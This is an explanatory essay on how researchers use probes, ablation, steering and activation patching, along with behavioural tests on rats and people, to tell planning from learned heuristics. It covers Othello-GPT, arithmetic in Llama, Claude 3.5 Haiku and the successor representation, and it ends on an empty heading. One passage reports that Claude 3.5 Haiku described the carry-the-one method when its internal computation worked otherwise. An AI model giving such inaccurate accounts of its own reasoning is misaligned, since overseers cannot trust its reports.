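# Telling planning from learned association in neural networks: the evidence from causal interventions

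## The distinction between planning and learned association, and the tools for testing it

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training sets the strength of the connections between them. A network that seems to look ahead may be planning, which means choosing its current action by using an internal representation of a future state or a sequence of future actions. It may instead be relying on learned association, a link from situation to action that training has fixed and that works without representing what the action leads to. Researchers often cannot tell the two apart from behaviour alone, so they change something inside the network and observe the effect on its actions. They have done this with language models and game-playing programs, and neuroscientists have done much the same with animal brains.

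### Two agents in a small maze

In a hypothetical grid of nine squares, an agent can leave its start square by a corridor to the left or one to the right. Each corridor runs two squares sideways and then two squares up, and food lies at the top of the right-hand one. The agent moves two squares right and two squares up, then eats the food.

One way to build this agent is with a table that lists a move for every square. The entry for the start square is "right", the entry for the right-hand bend is "up", and the entries for the left-hand corridor, which the agent entered early in training, lead back out. Nothing in the table represents the food or anything else ahead of the agent. A different agent stores the food's location and a map of the grid, and on each run it works out which sequence of moves leads to the food. An observer would see both agents make the same four moves every time.

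Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, calls the table "model-free" and the map "model-based". The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* lists the quantities involved as states, actions, the transitions that actions cause, and utilities, meaning how much each state is worth. The planner uses the transitions when it makes a choice, whereas the table stores only values learned from past rewards. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, the table takes little computation to run but cannot adjust to a changed environment until the agent has experienced the consequences, while a planner's search takes a lot of computation but lets it change course quickly.

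Real networks need not match either design. They may instead use heuristics, which fall between the two. A heuristic is a simple learned rule that gives a good answer in a limited set of situations, such as "at a fork, turn towards the smell of food". A network could hold a very large number of these rules.

### Definitions for networks that have no built-in map

In reinforcement learning, "planning" has usually meant that an agent consults an explicit model of its world, as the game-playing program MuZero does when it searches through possible moves. Most of the networks in dispute have no such part, so that definition would settle the question against them before anyone had looked. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a looser one for a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, whose apparent foresight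 might have come from complicated heuristics. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- these plans influence it when it acts.

This definition of planning does not depend on how the agent makes its predictions. Bush and colleagues argue that it stays close to older usage, since classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that reach a goal, and neuroscientists speak of choosing actions based on how desirable their outcomes are.

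Evaluation is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose there is food at the top of both corridors and a wall across the right-hand one. An agent that represents the right-hand food and heads for it will walk into the wall, whereas one that evaluates its plans will predict the dead end and turn left at the start.

The definition of planning needs different wording for language models, because they act by producing text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". Forward planning means that an early representation of "accountant" causes the model to produce that word later. Backward planning means that the same representation also shapes the steps in between, so the model writes "an" rather than "a" before "accountant".

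In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would not meet Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition, because any model can predict the word "is" without knowing which city comes next. Their two conditions do not require the model to compare alternatives, so a language model could satisfy both without meeting the definition that Bush and colleagues use. Some of the disagreement over whether networks "really" plan comes from this difference in definitions.

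### Reading a network's internal state

As a network processes an input, each of its units takes a numerical value called its activation, and a set of activations forms the network's internal state. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and refines that list through a stack of layers. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. If an early state contains a trace of a future word, the model must therefore have computed that trace from the text so far rather than copied it from the word itself.

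The usual tool for finding such traces is a probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations. The simplest probe computes Wh + b, where h is the list of activations and W and b are fitted to labelled examples. To probe the maze planner, one would vary the food's location over many runs, record the agent's activations at the start square in each run, label each record with the food's location, fit the probe, and test it on new runs.

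A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies this disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of the method. Hanna and Ameisen give the simple example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the model has no plan. Similarly, the table agent always finishes at the top of the right-hand corridor, so a probe can predict its destination from any of its states.

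This happens in trained networks too. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence representations about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations that the networks started with. When the networks started with random ones, the probes' accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%.

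Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list three ways an accurate probe can mislead. It may have detected a different property that correlates with the one of interest, later layers may never use the information, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. One safeguard against fitting noise is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. This comparison cannot show that the network uses the information, and Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for other methods to test.

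### Changing the internal state

Those other methods are interventions: deliberate changes to a network's activations or weights, made to see what changes downstream.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the maze planner stops reaching the food when the units that hold the food's location are set to zero, it needed those units. If it still reaches the food, it may nevertheless have been using them, because the network may hold the same information in a second place. Ablation also reveals little about what a component represented, because an agent too damaged to move would fail to reach the food too.

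Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to check a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model. They split the model's activations into features, components that each respond to one recognisable concept, and removed them in groups. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe and also affected the model's output flipped between 13% and 27% of its true-or-false answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the team repeated the test over five samples of the data, the gap narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%. A feature's weight in the probe is thus a poor guide to its effect on the model's output.

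In steering, researchers replace the activations h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. A common way to choose v is to average the activations over runs with food on the left and subtract the average over runs with food on the right. The difference is a candidate for the direction that represents "food on the left", and adding it when the food is on the right should send the planner the wrong way.

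Activation patching overwrites some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model then processes the Colosseum sentence again, with the activations at one layer and position replaced by those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", those activations carried enough information to change the answer. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

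Barez and colleagues give a formula for how much of the difference a patch carries over:

recovery = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

Suppose the score measures how strongly the maze agent prefers right to left on the start square. It is +4 in the recipient run, where food is on the right, and −4 in the donor run, where food is on the left. If patching in the donor's activations lowers the recipient's score to −3, the recovery is (−3 − 4) / (−4 − 4), or about 0.88. A value near 1 means the patched activations account for nearly all of the difference between the two runs.

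Patching can contradict a probe in either direction, so a probe's accuracy does not establish whether a component influences the network's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a network trained to count shapes in an image, which it processes as a grid of patches. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches that contained shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing their activations with those from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on such patches, but the same replacement could flip the answer from 1 to 2.

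Patching one place at a time can miss mechanisms that depend on several places together. For example, an agent that stored the food's location twice, and turned left only when both copies agreed, would not react to a patch on either copy alone. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this limitation for an idealised class of interactions between places in a network. With the simplest kind of connection, single-place patching cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of that class when two places interact, and 71.4% when five do. Barez and colleagues also estimate that the set of components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically explains only 60% to 80% of the variation in it.

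### Four signatures of planning

These tools can produce four kinds of evidence about whether a network plans. Each concerns the planned target, meaning the future state, word or goal that researchers take an internal representation to stand for.

Early timing is the weakest of these signs of planning. A representation can guide a choice only if it exists when the network makes that choice. The maze planner represents the food's location before its first move. If that representation appeared only after the agent entered the right-hand corridor, it could be a by-product of the turn. But a probe alone can establish early timing, so the result has all the weaknesses of probes.

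A coherent change after an edit is much more informative. If we change only "top right" to "top left" in the planner's internal state, the agent goes left, left, up, up. Both sideways moves change together, and the whole route fits the new destination. The table contains only entries for individual squares, so it has no destination to overwrite. If we change the start square's entry to "left", the agent steps left onto a square whose entry is still "right", steps back, and keeps moving between the two squares forever.

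Even if a single edit changes behaviour coherently, it might only have triggered a learned response, "take the left-hand corridor", that isn't tied to any particular place. If training had sometimes put the food at the bends as well as at the tops of the corridors, changing the target to the left-hand bend would test this. A planner would stop there after two moves, while an agent with only the learned response would carry on to the top. Counterfactual consistency means that every edit to the planned target makes the network behave as a planner with that target would. Establishing it takes many edits, and the informative ones are those for which a planner and a simpler mechanism would act differently.

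An agent could pass all of these tests and still be looking up its moves. The table could have a separate column for each of the four places where food appeared in training, with an entry for each of the eight other squares, making thirty-two entries in total. If an experimenter then edits whatever selects the column, the enlarged table always reproduces the planner's route. The agent uses a representation of where the food is, but it doesn't form or evaluate routes, so it doesn't meet the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use.

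Testing transfer to novel goals can distinguish planning from learned association. If the food is placed between the right-hand bend and the top, where it never was during training, the planner reaches it in three moves, but the table has no column for that goal. Unlike a table, a trained network can often respond sensibly to a goal that resembles familiar ones, so success is stronger evidence of planning when the new goal has less in common with the training set. Failure is harder to interpret because a planner with a mistake in its map would also miss the food.

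## Collections of learned rules as the rival explanation

A network that seems to plan may only have learned a very large number of heuristics, an explanation researchers call the "bag of heuristics" view. On this view, each layer contains many small rules, later layers use the results of earlier ones, and the network handles new situations by combining its rules in new ways. The broadest form of the view holds that all neural networks work only this way, and that larger ones are more capable because they have more rules and combine them better.

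A collection of learned rules is a much stronger rival explanation to planning than a table of moves. A table fails wherever it has no entry, but thousands of overlapping rules may cover almost every situation an experimenter thinks to try. The explanation also fits how networks learn, since training rewards correct outputs whatever computation produces them.

### Three versions and their predictions

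The simplest version is lookup, which both the maze table and its enlarged version use.

In the voting version, many weak rules each add a little to the score of some actions, and the action with the highest total wins:

score(a) = Σ hᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here hᵢ is how strongly rule i responds to the situation, and vᵢ(a) is how much it favours action a. In the maze, a smell of food from the right might add 2 to the score for "right", and a draught from the left might add 1 to the score for "left". No single rule determines the action, and none has to represent where the agent will end up.

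In the multi-step version, a rule can store a whole sequence of moves, such as "if food is at the top right and the corridor is clear, go right, right, up, up". An agent with enough of these rules would appear to have searched through its options when it had only recognised a pattern. The dispute over whether chess networks look ahead centres on this possibility.

| | Early timing | Coherent change after an edit | Counterfactual consistency | Novel goals |
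|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | No target needed | Only if a stored goal selects the actions | Only for stored goals | Fails |
| Voting rules | Scattered hints of the outcome | Scores shift, but later actions may not fit | Uneven | Works near familiar cases, then degrades |
| Multi-step rules | Target present | Switches to another stored sequence | Only for stored sequences | Fails unless a stored sequence fits |
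| Planning | Target present before the action | Whole route fits the new target | Holds for every reachable target | Works, apart from errors in the map |

Multi-step rules and planning make nearly the same predictions about timing and single edits. Experiments that stop there cannot separate them.

### Local rules behind an editable board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, had to predict a legal next move from only the list of squares played, without being given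 the rules or shown a board.

The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test for memorisation, the team trained another copy without any games that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still had an error rate of 0.02%, so the network could not have been looking up whole move sequences. Its training games might still have included some of the same boards, because different move orders can lead to the same position.

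Probes could read each square's contents from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that new board. Across 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. Across 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

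Edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board had coherent effects across 2,000 cases, many unlike anything in training. This is not evidence of planning, because the board is the present state of the game, not a future one, and the model had no goal to pursue. But if a collection of local rules can produce this result, similar results for a planned target do not rule out such a collection.

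Local rules seem to produce much of OthelloGPT's behaviour. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, describes a unit in an early layer that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It does not do the same for similar lines elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes makes mistakes that later layers correct. Other units respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and individual units in three of the later layers identified 75.2% of them almost perfectly. But ablating one of these units usually had little effect, and the team could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm.

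Later tests have supported this account only in part. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), a student's study, listed rules for when discs change colour and identified the units that seemed to follow them. It then left unchanged only the units whose rules applied to a given move and set the others to their average activation. In most layers, this reproduced the network's colour changes no better than setting every unit to its average. The study called this mild evidence against the idea that single units follow readable rules, but acknowledged that the code might have contained a bug.

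Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, had more success with a broader set of rules. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each unit. In one later layer, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units. Replacing the well-explained units with their trees left the network accurate, but removing those units sharply reduced its accuracy.

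Singh and colleagues also ablated the units tied to one line of discs. Away from the centre of the board, this cut a move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of those where a different line did. The units therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other mechanisms must also support it.

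### Arithmetic by many small votes

Arithmetic is a harder case for the heuristics view, because a short general method exists and a network could in principle learn it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four open language models, released between 2021 and 2024, prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to answer without writing out any working.

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of each model that mattered for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, those parts alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. Within the middle and late layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough. The team classified 91% of these units as heuristics. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even.

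The answers come from adding up these responses, as in the voting formula. Suppose one rule favours 150 to 180, a second favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours 140 to 165. Only 158 gets support from all three, although none of the rules can subtract.

Ablating all the units of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on the problems that heuristic applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The team also tracked Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models, through its training. Ablating 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined, so heuristics had not replaced an earlier, more general method.

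This is strong evidence for voting, but it has limits. The researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves and counted a unit as an example of one if its activity overlapped enough with the expected pattern. The models also processed numbers such as 226 as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that processes one digit at a time might learn something closer to the column-by-column method that children use.

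Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mixture in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. An approximate path combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92", while a lookup path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it plans.

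The researchers traced these paths in a simplified copy of the model and could not interpret the parts of the original that the copy failed to capture. They got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their results show that such mechanisms exist in this model, but not how common they are.

### Planners made of rules

A planning algorithm can itself consist of small rules, so finding such rules inside a network does not rule out planning. Suppose the maze agent holds one number for each of the nine squares. It sets the food's square to 0 and repeatedly updates every other square by the same rule, which adds 1 to the lowest number among the neighbouring squares reachable from it. With food at the top right, the start square gets 4 after four rounds. The agent then always moves to the neighbour with the lowest number.

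Each square's rule is trivial and local, but together the nine rules work out the distance to the food along every open route, and the agent uses those distances to choose its move. If the food moves to the untrained square above the right-hand bend, the start square gets 3 and the agent still finds the food. If a wall blocks the right-hand corridor, the numbers stop spreading there. "It only follows local rules" and "it plans" are both true of this agent, at different levels of description. A network that plays Sokoban appears to extend its plans with broadly similar small, repeated operations.

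If the rival to planning is a set of rules tied to particular situations, the two accounts still lead to different predictions, including about whether rules are reused. In the maze planner, the same nine rules serve every food location, so damaging one should disrupt every route through its square. If the routes were stored separately, damage could remove one and leave the rest intact. The Othello unit for A4 looks like a rule tied to its situation, because it does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

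Othello-GPT's reliance on many separate rules may reflect the design of transformers rather than a failure to learn something general. The network finishes computing the board state only in its later layers, and its early layers cannot use that result when they process the next move. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that many separate rules may be close to the best solution such a network can have.

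Other networks do reuse their parts. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as probes trained on that other game. Each network therefore used much the same board representation under both sets of rules, although it had been trained on both.

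In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in astronomical tables and lists of costs. It helps predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the sum is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Using a memorised fact about digits in so many settings counts against situation-specific rules, but a network can reuse a part without planning.

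The maze planner can also combine steps that never appeared together in training, because its rule for each square does not depend on which route the agent will take. Stored sequences would need something else to join them. The cleanest test of this difference would include every individual step in training but withhold certain combinations.

The existing evidence is less direct. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" using features for Texas, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model was combining two facts, though it also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Its training data had not been filtered to exclude these combinations.

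Models can also do badly at combining steps. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. With the largest dataset, fewer than 0.1% of single moves were illegal, but when the models had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second move had been as easy as the first, the two-move error rate would have stayed below about 0.2%. This suggests the models chain moves poorly, although generating two legal moves is a different task from choosing the first for the sake of the second.

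Failures can also help distinguish planning from learned rules. A planner with a wrong map should fail on every route that uses the faulty part, while a collection of rules should fail where its training coverage ends. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly, even for new systems. They then trained it further to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison model given the true masses and distances produced the correct law every time.

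Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network further to report the whole board, the boards it reported often had wrong squares but still gave the right set of legal moves. The network had learned little about the board beyond what its original task required. Both results are consistent with a collection of task-specific heuristics. But they depend on how a network responds to further training, so they do not directly show which mechanism it was using before.

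A collection of rules can make errors even on problems its rules cover, because the answer depends on their combined support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable heuristic units on average, but those units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Experimenters who look only for missing rules would misread such errors.

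### Whether heuristics are all there is

Critics of the broadest thesis object that nothing could refute it. If there is no limit on the number of rules or on how they combine, any computation counts as a bag of heuristics, including an explicit search. Defenders concede this but say the thesis is still useful because it leads researchers to look for pieces that people can understand. Critics reply that simple pieces don't guarantee an understandable whole. Each logic gate in a computer is simple, but nobody can understand a program by inspecting billions of gates.

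Defenders of the thesis could make it testable by setting limits, for example that each rule depends on fewer than five earlier ones. Another proposed test is whether a short description could generate the entire list of rules. If it could, the list is an algorithm written out in full. A list of unrelated exceptions would fail this test, but the maze planner's nine rules pass because one sentence generates them all.

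Such limits matter in a disagreement over how GPT-4 solves simple ciphers. The model can decode messages in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It does well on a shift of thirteen, by far the most common in online text, as one would expect if it had learned familiar patterns. But it also tends to do better on short shifts than on long ones, even though a shift of one is rare. Critics of the learned-rules explanation see this as a sign of a step-by-step procedure that accumulates errors. Defenders answer that the model may have separate rules for turning A into B, B into C and so on, with a limited ability to chain them. An intervention could help decide between these explanations, because damaging the rule for A should leave other letters mostly intact, while damaging a shared procedure should affect the whole alphabet.

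## Behavioural tests that change the value of an outcome or the route to it

Psychologists debated whether rats plan or rely on learned association long before researchers asked the same question about neural networks. According to the leading theory of the early twentieth century, reward strengthens the link between a situation and the action taken just before the reward, and a rat runs a familiar maze by following a chain of these links. Opponents of this theory could not read or edit a rat's internal state, so they let the rat learn something new outside the choice situation, then checked whether its choice changed before any new reward could retrain it.

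### Tolman's mazes

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of many junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every time and made steadily fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. The third group found no food until the eleventh day. A day later, these rats made about as few errors as those that had found food from the start.

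A single meal could hardly have strengthened the right link at every junction that much. The rats seem to have learned the layout while they wandered without reward, and the food gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

Latent learning experiments change the value of a place, while detour experiments change the paths to it. In 1946, Tolman's group trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route that began on a circular table. They then blocked that route and opened eighteen new paths that fanned out from the table. About a third of the rats took the path that pointed almost straight at the food's old location, more than took any other. A rat that had learned only a chain of turns should have preferred the paths next to the blocked one.

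This result does not prove that rats carry a "cognitive map", though textbooks often present it as proof. A lamp stood near the food, so a rat that had merely learned to run towards the light would have chosen the same path. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* points out that textbooks rarely mention the follow-up studies, whose results are complicated. Some researchers have argued for giving up the idea that mammals form such maps.

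### Spoiling the food

An animal pressing a lever in a plain box has fewer landmarks to follow. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then conditioned an aversion to the food the lever had delivered in the experimental group, and to the other food in the control group. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food.

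Experimenters must withhold food during the test. If pressing still delivered the spoiled food, a rat could learn during the test that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and a drop in pressing would not be evidence of what the rat had represented beforehand.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats. A later check confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. A stored value for "press the lever" cannot explain it either, because nothing had happened at the lever to change that value. The rats must have linked pressing to that particular food and taken the food's current value into account.

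This is planning in a minimal sense, because it requires knowing only that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The experiment does not show whether rats can plan a sequence of several steps.

Long training can remove this sensitivity. In a later experiment, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less once the food was spoiled, while rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as before. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces data from a similar comparison, between 120 and 360 rewards, in which the effect of devaluation also depended on the amount of training. Researchers usually interpret this as habit taking over from goal-directed action. If so, the same animal can make the same movement by different mechanisms at different times.

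Overtraining does not reliably have this effect, however. In other experiments, rats stayed sensitive to the food's value even after extended training. In people, one study reported habits after three days of pressing keys for snacks. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes five experiments that failed to induce habits, including attempts to repeat that study. One explanation it considers is that some of its tests simply told people that an outcome had lost its value, which may have prompted them to think about goals.

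### The two-step task

Devaluation gives roughly one observation per animal, because the food can only be spoiled once. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that provides a similar test on every trial. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On each trial they chose between two symbols, here called A and B. Choosing A led to one screen, say a green one, 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, while B had the opposite odds. On either screen they made a second choice, which might win money, and the chances of winning changed gradually throughout the task.

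Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen by the rarer route, and wins. A model-free learner repeats A, because A came before a reward. A planner works out the value of each symbol from the screens it leads to:

value of A = 0.7 × green + 0.3 × blue

value of B = 0.3 × green + 0.7 × blue

If the win raises the value of the blue screen by 0.10, A gains 0.03 and B gains 0.07. The planner therefore becomes more likely to switch to B, even though it has just won after choosing A.

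Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies. People tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the screen by the common or the rare route. In a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. Of the 17 people, 10 showed the planner's pattern, and 7 of those 10 also showed the model-free one.

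Brain scans made it harder to treat the two systems as separate. Researchers had associated a signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with model-free learning alone. Daw and colleagues found that the signal reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched people's choices.

### Habits that look like plans

A four-line table can produce the planner's pattern in the two-step task:

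- after a win on green, choose A;
- after a win on blue, choose B;
- after a loss on green, choose B;
- after a loss on blue, choose A.

An agent with this table uses the last outcome as a cue for its next choice and never predicts where that choice will lead. Yet after choosing A, landing on blue and winning, it switches to B, as a planner would. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated this agent and showed that it could learn the table by ordinary model-free learning.

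They also built a more capable version, the "latent-state" agent, which uses many past outcomes to keep a running estimate of which screen currently gives more reward. It has a fixed habit of choosing A when green is better and another of choosing B when blue is better. In a simplified version of the task with more predictable rewards, an ordinary model-free agent won on 59.4% of trials, a planner won on 64.9%, and the latent-state agent did about as well as the planner.

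Even the ordinary model-free agent could appear to plan in the simplified task. An agent with a strong preference has usually identified the better symbol, and choosing that symbol makes wins after common transitions and losses after rare ones more likely. The agent tends to repeat its choice after both, as a planner would, but only because its preference was already strong. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a known statistical correction removes this false signal. The correction does not remove the pattern the cue-based agents produce.

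The four-line table is fairly easy to detect, because only the most recent trial affects its choices, whereas earlier trials also affect a planner's choices. The latent-state agent is much harder to detect. Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from a planner by fitting models to its choices. However, the differences were small, and they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. Real experiments have far less data, and their subjects may mix strategies.

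Akam and colleagues doubt that this problem undermines most of the results from people, who typically do only about 200 trials and hear the rules beforehand. It takes many trials to discover that the location of a win predicts the next good choice. The problem is a greater concern in animal studies because animals usually need long training. Experimenters may also have to simplify the task for animals, since planning barely helps in the original. In simulations, the planner won 55.7% of the time and the model-free agent 55.8%. But making rewards more predictable also makes the location of a win a more reliable cue.

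As one remedy, Akam and colleagues propose reversing the links from time to time, so that A starts leading mostly to blue. A win on green would then no longer indicate which symbol to choose. An agent could still cope without planning, but only with a more complicated set of habits.

### The successor representation

Changing the links also exposes a shortcut that passes most of the older tests. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in the 1990s that an agent could store, for each state, a summary of the states that usually follow it. This summary is the successor representation, and it gives the value of a state as:

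V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′. R(s′) is the reward in that state. M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the agent expects starting from s, with later visits counting less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains how this lets computations similar to those of model-free learning produce flexible choices that look like planning.

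Suppose an agent in the two-corridor maze has walked to the top of both corridors many times. The food at the top right is worth 10, and there is now food worth 4 at the top left. Each extra step multiplies the weight of a visit by 0.9. The top is three steps from the first square of either corridor, so the relevant entry in M is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The right-hand corridor is worth 0.73 × 10 = 7.3 and the left-hand one 0.73 × 4 = 2.9, so the agent goes right.

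The experimenter now spoils the food at the top right and puts the agent directly on that square to taste it. R falls from 10 to 0 there, and so does the value of the right-hand corridor. Back at the start, the agent goes left at once, although it has never walked down the right-hand corridor and found spoiled food.

In another test, the food is fresh but the experimenter puts a wall between the right-hand bend and the top. The experimenter then places the agent at the bend, where it learns that the bend no longer leads to the food. But it has not walked from the first square since the wall went up, so the entry for that square in M is still 0.73. Back at the start, it goes right and walks into the wall. A planner with a step-by-step map would combine "the first square leads to the bend" with "the bend is blocked" and go left.

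| | Right-hand value from M | Left-hand value from M | Successor representation | Planner | Stored action values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 7.3 | 2.9 | Right | Right | Right |
| Food at top right spoiled | 0 | 2.9 | Left | Left | Right |
| Wall above the right-hand bend | 7.3 | 2.9 | Right | Left | Right |

This agent uses a representation of future states to choose. But M contains only totals and doesn't record order or actions, so the agent has no sequences to compare and does not plan in Bush and colleagues' sense.

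Latent learning, devaluation and the original two-step task all change rewards while the links stay fixed. An agent with a successor representation can therefore pass all three. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies this kind of model to Tolman's latent learning. Success on these tests is evidence against purely model-free learning, but it does not show that an animal or a person works through a route step by step.

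### Changing rewards and links in people

Researchers compared the two kinds of change by teaching 58 people two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward. The participants then saw the sequences again, starting from the middle pictures. In some games the two final pictures had swapped rewards, and in others each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture. Either change meant that the other starting picture now led to the larger reward, though participants had not seen the changed sequences from the start.

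A pure planner should adjust equally well to swapped rewards and swapped links, while a pure successor representation should not adjust to swapped links at all. People adjusted to both, but more to swapped rewards. They also took longer to answer after the links changed. The researchers concluded that people combine a successor representation with some step-by-step planning.

People might instead plan throughout but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. In a follow-up experiment to test this, people chose their way through the rooms of a castle. In one condition only a reward changed, but this made a different choice best in a middle room, so old predictions of where the route would end became wrong. People did worse here than when a changed reward left those predictions correct. This suggests that slow learning of links isn't the whole explanation.

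In a later, larger study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) gave 520 people a similar task, set in a virtual bar or apartment. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted well when the rewards changed, but after the links changed, they switched routes no more often than in a control condition with no reason to switch. This fits a successor representation even better than the earlier results do.

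But these people also adapted when a new reward appeared on a route they had rarely taken. An ordinary successor representation should fail there, because M contains almost no expected visits to that place. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have built M as if they moved at random, which would give every route some weight. A planner that learns rewards faster than links could produce the same pattern. The team considers the random-movement explanation more likely, partly because replanning should take time, yet people answered faster after the links changed (529 milliseconds) than after a reward changed (576 milliseconds). In the experiment with picture sequences, they answered more slowly after the links changed.

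### What choices alone can establish

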